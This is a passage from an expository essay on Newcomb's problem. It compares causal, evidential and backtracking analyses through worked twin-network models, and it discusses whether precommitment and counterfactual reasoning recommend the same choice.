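# Twin Networks and Precommitment in Newcomb Problems

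## Newcomb's problem, causal models and the question

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box (one-boxing) or take both boxes (two-boxing). Before the agent chooses, a predictor with an excellent record guesses what the agent will do. It puts the $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects one-boxing and leaves that box empty if it expects two-boxing. In Nozick's version, it also leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to choose at random, for example by tossing a coin. The agent knows all of this, and the contents of the boxes don't change after the predictor has filled the opaque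 box or left it empty.

| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent two-boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick restated the case for each choice in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), an instalment of Martin Gardner's *Scientific American* column. The argument for one-boxing is based on expected value. People who take one box almost always find the million, while people who take both almost always leave with $1,000, so the agent should take one. The argument for two-boxing is based on dominance, the principle that an option is better if it does better in every state. The million is already in the box or it is not, and either way two-boxing brings $1,000 more.

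Of the first 148 readers who sent Gardner a resolution, 89 would take one box and 37 would take both. The rest proposed some form of cheating or held that the problem, or the predictor, was impossible. Many of the one-boxers worked out how accurate the predictor must be for one-boxing to have the higher expected payoff. If the predictor is right with probability p whatever the agent does, the expected payoff is p × $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000 for two-boxing. These are equal at p = 0.5005, so the predictor need only be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The calculation assumes that a second million is worth as much to the agent as the first. It also assumes that the agent should weigh outcomes by their probability *given* the act, which two-boxers deny.

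Two theories of rational choice have developed around that disagreement. Both score an act by a weighted average of its possible payoffs, but they assign different weights. Kment writes in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination* that in evidential decision theory (EDT) the worth of an option depends on its evidential connections to the possible outcomes, while in causal decision theory (CDT) it depends on the agent's beliefs about its causal connections to them. A follower of EDT imagines learning that she has done the act, works out what else she would then believe, and picks the act that would be the best news. According to the LessWrong entry *Newcomb's Problem*, a follower of CDT imagines the world exactly as it is up to the moment of the act, changes only the act, and lets events run forward. EDT therefore favours one-boxing and CDT two-boxing.

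CDT has several formulations. Allan Gibbard and William Harper weighted outcomes by the probability of conditionals ("if I were to take one box, the million would be there"). David Lewis averaged over hypotheses about what depends on the agent's present acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, such versions agree wherever their background assumptions hold, including in Newcomb's problem, so working with only one of them does little harm.

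Precommitment means fixing one's act in advance. An agent can also precommit to a policy, a rule that specifies an act for each thing she might observe. In Newcomb's problem the timing matters. A number of Gardner's correspondents wrote that if the prediction came after they had begun to think about the problem, they would try to settle on one box so that the predictor could detect this, and that otherwise they would take both. Defenders of CDT can partly agree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, they can grant that a rational person would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to one-box, and still hold that one-boxing is irrational once the boxes are in place. On that view, the best preparation disposes a person to act irrationally, which is odd enough to deserve a closer look with better tools.

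### Causal models as short programs

The tools come from the study of causation in statistics and computer science, much of it the work of Judea Pearl. A structural causal model is a list of equations, each of which sets one variable from its causes and from random background variables. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four components: the background variables, whose values come from outside the model; the variables inside the model; one function for each inside variable; and a probability distribution over the background variables. One can read such a model as a short program with random inputs. Their first example has two dice:

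```
U1 = roll of a fair die
U2 = roll of a fair die
X  = U1 + U2
Y  = U1 - U2
```

Only the first two lines involve chance, and the results of their dice rolls determine everything else. The program has no loops, and no line uses a variable that a later line computes. Its graph, which has an arrow from each cause to its effect, therefore has no cycles, meaning no chain of arrows leads from a variable back to itself. Bareinboim and colleagues assume that all their models have no cycles.

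A program like this can answer three kinds of query. Conditioning updates the probabilities for one variable after another is observed. If someone reports that the dice sum to 2, both must show 1, so the probability that the difference Y is 0 rises from 1/6 to 1. An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all other equations unchanged. Suppose the person reading out the sum lies and announces "2" whatever the dice show. This is do(X = 2), and the probability that Y = 0 stays at 1/6 because the lie does not affect the dice. A counterfactual query combines an observation with an intervention that may contradict it, to determine what would have happened if X had been different, given what did happen.

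Bareinboim and colleagues also have a medical example in which the three queries give very different numbers. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to some disease. Most of the resistant patients show a symptom, nobody else does, and doctors prescribe a drug mainly to patients with the symptom. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else. Among patients who took the drug, 74% survive, against 32% of those who did not. Yet if a health official gave the drug to everyone, 25% would survive, and if the official withheld it from everyone, 40% would. The drug looks good in the records because most of the people who get it would have done well anyway. Of the untreated patients who died, about 2% would have lived if they had received the drug. The figure is so low because dying without treatment is strong evidence that a patient had no resistance, and the drug saves only those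 who have it.

This model is close to Newcomb's problem, because resistance is a common cause of treatment and survival, just as some state of the agent is presumably a common cause of the act and the prediction. An agent who treats the 74% as a reason to take the drug makes the mistake that two-boxers, rightly or wrongly, accuse one-boxers of making.

The three queries also require different amounts of information. Records of what people did are enough for conditioning. Predicting the effect of an intervention requires an experiment or some knowledge of the causal structure. Even a perfect experiment does not settle a counterfactual. *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy*, a short note, points out that nobody can go back to subjects who took a drug and see how the same people would have fared without it. Answering a counterfactual requires the equations themselves, or at least some of their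 properties.

### The twin network

Given the equations, one can answer any counterfactual query in three steps. The first, abduction, updates the probabilities of the background variables given the observation. The second, intervention, replaces the equation for the variable being intervened on with a constant. The third, prediction, computes the result from the altered equations and the updated probabilities.

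Abduction makes the bookkeeping awkward. Two dice are independent before the throw, but after a report that they sum to 7, the value of each die fixes the value of the other. In general one has to store a joint distribution over all the background variables at once, and *"What if?" in Probabilistic Logic Programming* (2023) gives this as the reason for the method that Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Probabilistic Evaluation of Counterfactual Queries*, developed to avoid it. Their device is the twin network. The recipe, as *Estimating Categorical Counterfactuals via Deep Twin Networks* (2021) lays it out, starts by copying the model and marking each copied variable with a star. The unstarred half stands for the factual world and the starred half for the counterfactual one. The background variables stay single, and both halves read from them. In the starred half one cuts the arrows into the variable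 X\* and sets it to the value x. What remains is ordinary conditioning on the enlarged model:

P(Y\* = y | E = e, X\* = x)

One enters the observation, E = e, only in the factual half. It changes the probabilities of the shared background variables, and through them the probabilities in the starred half. *A Language for Counterfactual Generative Models* (Tavares, Koppel and colleagues, 2021) presents a programming language built around the same idea. In that language, a counterfactual is a condition and an intervention, ordered so that the intervention changes the outcome but not the evidence.

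A twin network can be up to twice the size of the original model. This is manageable because the computation needed for exact calculation depends largely on treewidth, a measure of how tangled a graph is, and *On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (2022) proves that the twin network's treewidth is at most twice that of the original plus one. For programs in the probabilistic language ProbLog, *Efficient Counterfactual Reasoning in ProbLog via Single World Intervention Programs* (2026) also requires that the program have a unique solution of the right kind, which is guaranteed if it has no cycles. Newcomb's problem in its original form easily meets this condition, but some related problems do not, at least as people first tend to draw them.

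A small example shows the whole procedure. The computer scientist James Koppel, in his essay *What is a Counterfactual*, describes a game in which a player bets on a number, a dealer rolls a die, and the player wins if the bet is within 1 of the roll. Mary bets on 2 and loses. An onlooker who saw her lose, but did not see the die, remarks that she should have bet on 4. Would she have won? The twin network for this question has one roll and two bets:

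```
R  = roll of a fair die                (shared by both halves)

B  = 2                                 (factual half)
W  = "win" if B is within 1 of R, otherwise "lose"

B* = 4                                 (counterfactual half)
W* = "win" if B* is within 1 of R, otherwise "lose"
```

| Roll | Bet on 2 (factual) | Bet on 4 (counterfactual) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | win | lose |
| 2 | win | lose |
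| 3 | win | win |
| 4 | lose | win |
| 5 | lose | win |
| 6 | lose | lose |

In the abduction step, we infer from Mary's loss that the roll was 4, 5 or 6, each with probability 1/3. The intervention sets her bet to 4, and prediction applies the rule of the game to the three remaining rolls. She wins on two of them, so her chance of winning would have been 2/3. Someone who didn't know she had lost would have put her chance of winning with a bet on 4 at only 1/2, because they couldn't have ruled out the other rolls.

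Koppel then changes the example so that the dealer, for no particular reason, rolls with a different hand depending on the number the player picks. Had Mary bet on 4, the dealer would have made a different roll. We can learn nothing about that roll from her actual loss, so her chance of winning goes back to 1/2. No quantity of records or experiments could distinguish this dealer from the ordinary one, because they differ only in the counterfactual and the win rate for every bet is the same under both.

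Balke and Pearl, in *Counterfactual Probabilities* (1994, posted online in 2013), make the same point with an example about a party. Bob does what Ann does 90% of the time, whether she attends or stays away. Tonight both are absent, and we want to know the probability that Bob would have come if Ann had. If the exceptions arise because he is sometimes ill or busy, the probability is 90%. If they arise only because he is sometimes angry with Ann and then does the opposite of what she does, it is 100%, because he would have come tonight if he were angry. Without knowing the mechanism, we can only use the percentages to put bounds on the probability.

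A twin network is only as good as its builder's decision about what the two halves share. This decision is rarely controversial for dice and parties, but in Newcomb's problem it is nearly the whole dispute, because the two sides disagree about whether the content of the opaque box should stay the same when one imagines the agent choosing differently.

### The model for Newcomb's problem

Comparing the methods requires a version of Newcomb's problem with every number specified. In the model below, the disposition D is the state of the agent that the predictor reads and that later produces the act A. The prediction P matches D 99% of the time, and its errors are independent of everything else. V is the payoff in dollars.

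```
U = "one" with probability q, otherwise "two"
N = "error" with probability 0.01, otherwise "correct"

D = U
A = D
P = D if N is "correct", the opposite of D if N is "error"
V = (1,000,000 if P is "one", otherwise 0) + (1,000 if A is "two", otherwise 0)
```

U and N are the background variables. U stands for whatever made the agent the sort of person she is, and q is the probability that it made her a one-boxer. The model leaves q open, because different people will come to the problem with different opinions of themselves. D has an equation of its own, separate from U, so that one can intervene on the disposition as well as on the act. Between them the two background variables allow four cases:

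| Disposition and act | Prediction | Probability | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | one | 0.99 × q | $1,000,000 |
| one | two | 0.01 × q | $0 |
| two | two | 0.99 × (1 − q) | $1,000 |
| two | one | 0.01 × (1 − q) | $1,001,000 |

The setup is simplified in three ways. The agent never acts against her disposition unless an intervention makes her do so, so every mistake is the predictor's. The predictor is equally accurate about both kinds of agent. The payoff counts dollars at face value, as Gardner's readers did. An accuracy of 99% is so far above the threshold of 50.05% that the expectation argument does not depend on the exact figure.

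In this notation, EDT ranks acts by E[V | A = a], the expected payoff conditional on the act, and CDT ranks them by E[V | do(A = a)], the expected payoff under an intervention on the act. To get advice from a twin network, one enters the agent's observations in the factual half, sets her choice in the starred half first to "one" and then to "two", and compares the expected values of V\*. Precommitment seems different, because the agent fixes her disposition, or a whole policy, before the line for P has run, when there is nothing yet to observe.

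Computing a counterfactual in a twin network and precommitting both involve imagining a different choice from the one the agent would otherwise make, then following its consequences through the equations. An exchange between Koppel and Chris Leong, who had offered a bounty for an explanation of counterfactuals, raised the suspicion that the two procedures are the same in Newcomb's problem. But the twin network carries over facts from the actual world, while precommitment happens before those facts exist. Do the two procedures recommend the same choice?

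## The original problem with closed boxes

With the boxes closed, the agent has seen nothing that bears on what the opaque one holds. The only relevant thing she may know is what she herself is about to do, so that is what we enter in the factual half of the twin network. The factual half is the model as it stands. The starred half shares U and N with it and differs in one line, the equation for the act:

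```
D* = U
A* = the act under consideration
P* = D* if N is "correct", the opposite of D* if N is "error"
V* = (1,000,000 if P* is "one", otherwise 0) + (1,000 if A* is "two", otherwise 0)
```

Suppose she in fact one-boxes. Abduction then fixes U at "one", since nothing else in the model produces that act, and leaves N at its old 1% chance of error, since N has no influence on the act. The intervention cuts A\* off from D\*. But D\* still depends on U and is still "one", so the million is in the imagined box with probability 0.99 whichever act we assign to A\*. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Taking both is worth 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. If she in fact two-boxes, U is "two", the million is there with probability 0.01, and the same calculations give $10,000 for one box and $11,000 for both.

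| What she in fact does | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxes | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Two-boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in each row. An agent who hasn't made up her mind can average the rows with weights q and 1 − q. One-boxing is then worth $10,000 + $980,000 × q, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever q is, so she doesn't need to settle q. With q at one half, the values are $500,000 and $501,000. Gallow (2022), in *Causal counterfactuals without miracles or backtracking*, gives the general reason. In CDT, the utility of an option is an average of its utilities conditional on each choice the agent might make, so an option that does better conditional on every choice does better overall.

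This is a numerical version of the dominance argument. Kment derives two-boxing's $1,000 advantage from Gibbard and Harper's version of CDT. The agent is certain that the predictor filled the opaque box or left it empty yesterday, and that nothing she does now can change that. Her probability that the million would be there if she took one box therefore equals her probability that it would be there if she took both, and each equals her probability that it is there, so this probability cancels when the two options are compared. Kment adds a related argument that goes back to Nozick. If the agent knew what the opaque box held, she would take both boxes whatever it held, so she may as well defer to that better-informed version of herself now.

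One-boxers can accept every number in the table. They compare the top left entry with the bottom right one, $990,000 with $11,000, because those are what the two kinds of people take home on average. The other two entries describe one-boxers by disposition who take both boxes and two-boxers by disposition who take one, and no such people exist in this model. David Lewis, quoted in Price's (2011) *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence*, conceded that one-boxers are "richly pre-rewarded" but denied that this proves anything. He thought the two sides had reached a standoff.

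Price tries to break it with Lewis's own account of chance. Lewis held that rational people normally match their expectations to the known chances, but he made an exception for someone with a crystal ball, who may go by what the ball shows. According to Price, that exception amounts to siding with EDT in some decision problems, including some Newcomb problems. He proposes treating causation itself as strange in such cases, so that causal and evidential dependence coincide. He would one-box with the most supernatural predictors and two-box in more realistic cases. In terms of the model, he disputes whether the starred half should hold P\* fixed when A\* changes, but not how to reason once it does.

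### Changing the disposition instead of the act

Now restore the equation for the act and replace the line for the disposition:

```
D* = the disposition under consideration
A* = D*
P* = D* if N is "correct", the opposite of D* if N is "error"
```

U is still in the model, but nothing in the starred half depends on it any more. What the agent's actual act revealed about U therefore makes no difference, and the two rows of the table become identical. With D\* set to "one", the act is one-boxing and the million is there with probability 0.99, so the expected value is $990,000. With D\* set to "two", the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

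An agent who commits before the prediction has no observation to condition on, so she computes E[V | do(D = d)] and again gets $990,000 and $11,000, minus any cost of committing. For the closed boxes, the twin network and precommitment are therefore the same procedure if the intervention is on the disposition, but not if it is on the act. The two interventions give opposite advice, even though the model, evidence and formula are the same.

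The recipe for a twin network doesn't determine which of the two variables to replace. This question doesn't come up in the dice game with Mary and her losing bet, because nobody reads the state of mind that produced her bet. Here the predictor does read it, so the choice of variable changes the expected payoff by $980,000. The equations also leave open whether a person standing in front of the boxes chooses her disposition or only her act.

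EDT reaches $990,000 and $11,000 without intervening on anything, for two reasons. First, conditioning on the act is the same as conditioning on the disposition, because A always equals D in the model. E[V | A = one] is the expected payoff among agents who one-box, and those are the agents with D = "one". Second, conditioning on D gives the same figures as intervening on D, because U affects the payoff only through D, so D and V have no common cause. This is not true of variables in general, and it failed in the drug example, where treatment and survival had a common cause.

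The exact match in the shared model depends on agents never acting against their disposition. Suppose instead that they do so 5% of the time, that the predictor still reads the disposition with 99% accuracy, and that q is one half. An agent who one-boxes then has a one-boxing disposition with probability 0.95, so the million is there with probability 0.95 × 0.99 + 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.941. EDT therefore values one-boxing at $941,000 and two-boxing at $60,000, and these values vary with q. Setting the disposition to one-boxing is worth $990,050 and setting it to two-boxing is worth $10,950, whatever q is. Both calculations still favor one-boxing.

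### One's own intention as evidence

The rows of the table use what the agent is about to do as evidence for working out whether she should do it. *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* (Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl, 2015) turns this idea into a general decision rule. In the case designed to illustrate it, the rule does far better than plain conditioning or plain intervention.

A greedy casino installs two slot machines. Which one a gambler feels drawn to depends on whether she is drunk and whether a machine is blinking, in a pattern that the casino has worked out and the gamblers have not. The machines sense both conditions and pay least on the one she is drawn to:

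| Gambler | Wins on the machine she is drawn to | Wins on the other machine |
|---|---|---|
| Sober | 10% | 50% |
| Drunk | 20% | 40% |

Half of the gamblers are drunk, so people who follow their inclination win 15% of the time. State inspectors, checking that the machines meet a legal minimum win rate of 30%, pay randomly chosen gamblers to play randomly chosen machines and find a win rate of exactly 30% on both. Neither set of data favors either machine. Standard learning algorithms, which in effect estimate the inspectors' figures, never do better than choosing a machine by coin toss.

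The rule is to choose the act a that maximises

E[Y(X = a) | X = x]

where x is what the agent was about to do and Y(X = a) is the result she would get from doing a. For a gambler drawn to the first machine, staying there wins 15% of the time, and from the payout rates one can work out that switching wins 45%. The same holds for a gambler drawn to the second. Her inclination carries information about drink and lights that she has no other access to, and she uses it by going against it.

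Some of these counterfactuals can be measured by experiment. The experimenter interrupts people just before they act, records what they were going to do, and then randomly assigns the act within each group of people who had the same intention. Yang and Bareinboim (2025), in *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences*, therefore place the quantity this measures among the few counterfactuals that can in principle be sampled, unlike, for example, the probability that a given person would recover with a treatment but not without it. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents the same criterion and extends it from single choices to sequences of decisions.

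In Newcomb's problem the rule favours two-boxing, as the table shows. An agent who is about to take one box compares $990,000 for one-boxing with $991,000 for two-boxing, and an agent who is about to take both compares $10,000 with $11,000. The casino case differs because a gambler's hidden condition determines which machine is better for her. The prediction doesn't determine which act is better, because V is a sum and taking both boxes adds $1,000 whatever P is. The agent's intention is therefore strong evidence about how much money she will get, but no evidence about which act would get her more.

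A person can average $991,000, the largest number in the table, by leaning towards one box, letting the predictor see it, and taking both at the last moment, but only if the predictor reads just her first inclination. The casino's machines do this, since they sense drink and lights, which reflection doesn't change. The predictor in the shared model instead reads the state that produces the act itself. A person who reliably overrides her first inclination is in the state of a two-boxer, so she averages $11,000.

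### Changing the background and keeping the equations

Intervening on the act breaks an equation. In the shared model, nobody with a one-boxing disposition takes both boxes, and the $991,000 in the table is the payoff for someone with that disposition who takes both anyway. If we instead imagine a different act and keep every equation intact, something earlier must also have been different. Conditionals that trace a change back to its causes in this way are called backtracking counterfactuals. The philosopher Terence Horgan brought them into the debate on Newcomb's problem in 1981 to defend one-boxing.

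Von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers (2022), in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, formalized backtracking counterfactuals within structural causal models. They start from the premise that if the laws and the initial conditions together fix everything that happens, then an event could have gone differently only if the laws had failed somewhere or the initial conditions had differed. Lewis supposed that the laws failed, in a "small miracle" just before the event, and Pearl's interventions are a tidier version of the same idea. Backtracking keeps the laws intact and supposes that the initial conditions were different.

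Their example has three variables: X equals its background variable, Y is X plus a second background variable, and Z is X plus Y plus a third. We observe X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background values must be 1, 1 and −1. We then ask what Z would have been if Y had been 3. An intervention sets Y to 3 and leaves X at 1, which gives Z = 3. If all the equations stay intact, the background variable of X or Y, or both, must change to raise Y by 1. Raising only Y's background variable again gives Z = 3. Raising only X's gives Z = 4, because X also affects Z directly. If the two share the change equally, Z is 3.5.

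The question has no single answer until we add a rule for how the background may vary. Von Kügelgen and his co-authors use a probability distribution over the imagined background values given the actual ones, which would normally favour small changes. The procedure then resembles the usual three steps. We update the actual and imagined background variables jointly on what happened and what we are supposing, drop the actual ones, and run the unchanged equations on the imagined ones.

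For the closed boxes, the starred half now has its own background variables:

```
U*, N* = background values of the imagined world, close to U and N
D* = U*
A* = D*
P* = D* if N* is "correct", the opposite of D* if N* is "error"
```

Suppose the agent one-boxes and asks what she would have got by taking both. A\* can be "two" only if U\* is "two". Nothing requires N to change, so the predictor is still right with probability 0.99, expects two-boxing and leaves the box empty. The expected value of two-boxing is therefore $11,000, against $990,000 for one-boxing. An agent who in fact two-boxes gets the same figures, expecting $11,000 where she would have expected $990,000 by one-boxing. The imagined two-boxer has a different history, which the predictor saw, so this twin network favours one-boxing even though nobody has committed to anything and we have intervened on neither the act nor the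 disposition.

The result is so clean because U is the only background variable that affects the act. Put the 5% slips back in, and take an agent who one-boxes in line with her disposition. She might have taken both boxes because she was a different sort of person, in which case the box would probably have been empty, or because her hand slipped, in which case it would probably have been full. If w is the weight on the change of disposition, two-boxing is worth

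$991,000 − $980,000 × w

which falls below $990,000 as soon as w exceeds 1/980, or about 0.1%. To get two-boxing out of a backtracking counterfactual, then, one must be nearly certain that a different choice would have been a fluke.

CDT and EDT are both settings of that dial. If only the slip may vary, the values are those of CDT. At the opposite extreme, which von Kügelgen and his co-authors mention as a possibility, one ignores what actually happened and draws the imagined background afresh from its original distribution. The result is ordinary conditional expectation, which is EDT. Later work has looked for principled ways of setting the dial. *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals* (2026) objects that unrestricted backtracking may revise background variables unrelated to the imagined change, and separates the choice of which variables may vary from the choice of how they vary.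 *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) notes that one can move smoothly from allowing backtracking to forbidding it by holding more variables fixed. If we hold P fixed in the network above, the predictor has misread the imagined two-boxer. She gets exactly $1,000 more than the actual one-boxer, so two-boxing dominates again.

### Should a decision rest on backtracking?

Gallow borrows an example from Frank Jackson in which two people stand at the top of a tall building. One says that the other would die if he jumped. The other replies that he has no death wish, so if he jumped, there would be a safety net. This reply is a backtracking counterfactual. Each remark is true when one holds the right things fixed, but only the first helps someone decide whether to jump, because anyone who acted on the second would die.

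A one-boxer can reply that the correlation in the example becomes less reliable when people act on it than the one in Newcomb's problem does. People who want to live do not jump without a net, but someone who jumps *because* of this argument no longer fits that pattern. The predictor's record, however, covers people who one-box for any reason, including this kind of argument. I think the reply succeeds against the example. It doesn't answer a more general objection, which follows from a theorem in *Backtracking Counterfactuals*.

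According to the theorem, two models that produce the same values from the same background variables have the same backtracking counterfactuals, even if their arrows run differently. Suppose the predictor in the shared model instead waits, watches the act through a slightly faulty camera, and then fills the box. The act now causes the prediction, so CDT one-boxes, as the other theories do. The backtracking values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as when the box was full or empty before the agent walked in. To a defender of CDT, a method that treats these two situations alike ignores the one fact that matters. EDT also treats them alike, but its defenders don't consider this a fault.

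Von Kügelgen and his co-authors think backtracking suits diagnosis and explanation, but they don't offer it as a general replacement for interventions. They grant that someone who wants to know how to change a loan decision needs to know what would follow from raising her income, which is a question about interventions. The psychology research they cite is consistent with this. People tend to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined event, but most don't when asked about its effects. Deliberation seems more like asking about effects, although how people usually read a conditional hardly settles which reading they should act on.

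The case in favour starts from the miracle. If physics is deterministic, an agent who supposes that she acts differently while the whole past stays as it was is supposing something that the laws exclude. Gallow shows with a pair of bets that this can cost money. In each of them, the agent is certain that the left-hand column is the true one:

| | No miracle ever happens / The universe began in state c | A miracle happens / It began in some other state |
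|---|---|---|
| Bet a | $10 | $0 |
| Bet b | $1 | $11 |

Bet a is obviously better, since she is certain that it pays $10 and that b pays $1. But if the bet is about miracles, CDT with Lewis's counterfactuals favours b. If she takes a, then choosing b would have involved a miracle and paid $11. If she takes b, then choosing a would have involved a miracle and paid nothing. Bet b therefore does better conditional on either choice. Backtracking counterfactuals give the right answer here, but they lead to the parallel mistake when the bet is about the initial state of the universe. If she takes a, then choosing b would have required a different initial state, and b would have paid $11.

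A backtracking twin network goes wrong in the same way. The agent can enter the initial state as an observation in the factual half, but the starred half no longer holds it fixed once she imagines acting otherwise. This did no harm with the closed boxes, where her own choice was her only evidence about the background. It matters more when she has observed something else about the background.

### When the past fixes the act

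Gallow wants to keep both the laws and the past fixed. He evaluates each conditional in a causal model, holding fixed whatever isn't downstream of the act. Her choice of bet has no causal influence on whether a miracle occurs or on the initial state, so whichever bet she took, there would have been no miracle and the initial state would have been the same. CDT then favours bet a both times. If the laws would have held and the initial state would have been the same, it seems to follow that she would have acted just as she did. Gallow has to deny that this follows, which means giving up a rule of inference that most theories of conditionals include. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction isn't downstream of the act either, so his conditionals hold it fixed and two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead.

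The review essay *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking* raises eleven objections, and the last is the most awkward for a theory of choice. Under Gallow's theory, an agent accepts a bet that pays $1 if there is no miracle and loses $1 if there is one. She also accepts a bet on the initial state with the same terms. But the theory gives no verdict on a single bet that combines the two, because no admissible model contains the act, the miracle and the initial state together. One would expect a theory that endorses each bet separately to evaluate the combined bet too.

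Kment draws a different lesson from the same family of cases, which Arif Ahmed devised. In one, raising your arm pays $10 if a proposition P is true and loses $1 if it is false, while keeping it down pays $1 if P is true and loses $10 if it is false. P is the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe and the actual laws together necessitate that you keep your arm down. Because P is about yesterday, you can't influence it, and raising your arm is $9 better whether P is true or false. But if you are certain of determinism, you know that if you raise your arm, P is false and you lose $1, and that if you keep it down, P is true and you win $1. Following dominance therefore looks like a mistake, and exactly the same reasoning supports two-boxing. Kment argues that backtracking doesn't solve the problem either, because a slightly reworded P stays fixed even when you imagine a different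 past, so the $9 advantage returns.

Kment's own rule is to hold fixed every fact that the decision does not causally affect, and to evaluate each act on the assumption that it is compatible with those facts. If an agent is certain that the past and the laws leave her choice open, the assumption adds nothing, and the rule agrees with CDT. If she is certain that they fix her choice, assuming that one-boxing is compatible with the facts is the same as assuming that she one-boxes, and the rule agrees with EDT. At 99% accuracy, with even odds on the million, the first agent values two-boxing at $501,000 and one-boxing at $500,000, while the second values one-boxing at $990,000 and two-boxing at $11,000. The shared model fits the second case, because U fixes D, D fixes A, and all of this happens before the agent reaches the boxes. An agent who took the model literally and followed Kment's rule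 would therefore take one box.

If an agent is unsure whether the past fixes her choice, the value of each act is a weighted average of the two evaluations. Suppose she assigns probability d to her choice being fixed and, if it is fixed, considers the two acts equally likely. The weight on EDT's figures is then d / (2 − d), because supposing an act possible counts somewhat against the hypothesis that the past ruled one out. One-boxing comes out ahead when that weight exceeds 1/980, which happens when d exceeds 2/981, or about 0.2%.

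James Joyce, a defender of CDT, holds that if the past and the laws fix what you do, you aren't really facing a choice, so you should deliberate as if they didn't. Kment replies with a bet on determinism. Betting on it pays $1,000,000 if determinism is true and nothing otherwise; betting against it loses $1,000,000 if determinism is true and pays $1 otherwise. By Joyce's reasoning, a person who is nearly certain that determinism is true should ignore that possibility and bet against it to win the dollar.

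Kment's rule also has an odd feature. Suppose the agent becomes certain that the past gives one of the two acts a chance of 99%, then 99.9%, then 99.99%. The values of the two acts stay at $500,000 and $501,000. When she becomes certain that the chance is 100%, they jump to $990,000 and $11,000. Kment answers that her relevant beliefs jump as well. As long as both acts are possible, assuming that an act is possible leaves the probability of the million at one half. When only one of them is possible, the same assumption moves that probability to 99% or 1%. This explains the jump, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks that chances of 99.99% and 100% should make practically the same difference to what one does. Such a person has to find fault with the assumption itself.

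## Drawing the choice before the prediction

Intervening on the act favours two-boxing and intervening on the disposition favours one-boxing, so it matters which of them a person in front of the boxes can change. Koppel and Leong reached this question in January 2022, in the comments under Leong's bounty. Koppel did not see what counterfactuals had to do with Newcomb's problem. He wrote that you first decide to be a one-boxer or a two-boxer, then the predictor fills the boxes by a rule, and later you act by a rule. In his view, all the reasoning runs forward, and the only odd thing is that the choice in question happens long before you meet the boxes. He saw no step where you learn something about the actual world and use it to work out an imagined one, which is what twin networks are used for.

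Leong replied that this was precommitment. Everyone agrees about what to do if you can commit in advance, he said, and the puzzle becomes interesting when an agent faces the boxes without having had that chance. Koppel agreed that his version looks identical to precommitment when drawn as a graph, but he also thought it represented the usual story faithfully. He argued that a paradox arises only if you can be a two-boxer, by picking up both boxes, after the predictor has classified you as a one-boxer. To represent this, the graph must have more than one node for two-boxing, and the nodes must take different values.

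After intervening on a decision, CDT works out only the decision's effects. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells an agent to choose the output of her decision procedure, taking into account every place where someone runs or predicts that procedure, so it revises earlier events too. Leong also asked how to decide which earlier events to revise, a question Koppel's graph does not address.

### An arrow that points backward

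Suppose we draw only what the story mentions: the act A, the prediction P and the payoff V. The act and the prediction both affect the payoff, so each gets an arrow to V. They also agree 99% of the time, and a graph with no connection between them except through V would make them independent. An arrow from P to A would mean that changing the prediction changes what the agent does, although she hasn't seen it. An arrow from A to P produces the right agreement, but it runs from today to yesterday. (If she could see the prediction, we would need both arrows, and the graph would have a cycle.)

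MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, draw an arrow from the act A to the prediction P in their simplest graph of the problem, but note that it does not stand for a cause. The arrow is harmless if one uses the graph only for conditioning, because the graph then only needs to record which variables carry information about which. But if one uses the graph for interventions, intervening on A also changes P, so one-boxing comes out ahead, as if the act could change a prediction already made.

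In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) appeals to the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two things are correlated and neither causes the other, they have a common cause. A causal graph of Newcomb's problem therefore needs a node earlier than both the act and the prediction, with a path to each. In the shared model, that node is the disposition D. People who accept such a node can still disagree about what it stands for and whether the agent can set it.

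### Three ways to write the program

Koppel's own version has a single node for the choice and the predicted choice:

```
C = U
P = C if N is "correct", the opposite of C if N is "error"
V = (1,000,000 if P is "one", otherwise 0) + (1,000 if C is "two", otherwise 0)
```

The program has no separate line for the choice at the boxes, because C already covers it. Setting C gives the same values as setting the disposition, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing, so the agent should one-box. The program is short and has no cycle, but it can't express the idea that persuades two-boxers, that the agent could now do something other than what the predictor read. Using a single node therefore doesn't refute the argument for two-boxing, because the argument can't be stated in this model.

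Alternatively, a model can include two copies of the choice and let an intervention separate them. In the shared model, the predictor reads D and the agent carries out A. Setting A doesn't change D, so two-boxing comes out $1,000 ahead. MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that would measure these values. An experimenter finds people sufficiently like the agent, assigns each of them an act at random, and records what they receive. The experimenter has to stand outside the system so that the predictor could not have foreseen the assignment. This describes well what happens when somebody forces a participant's hand onto the second box, but one-boxers doubt that it describes a participant who makes up her own mind.

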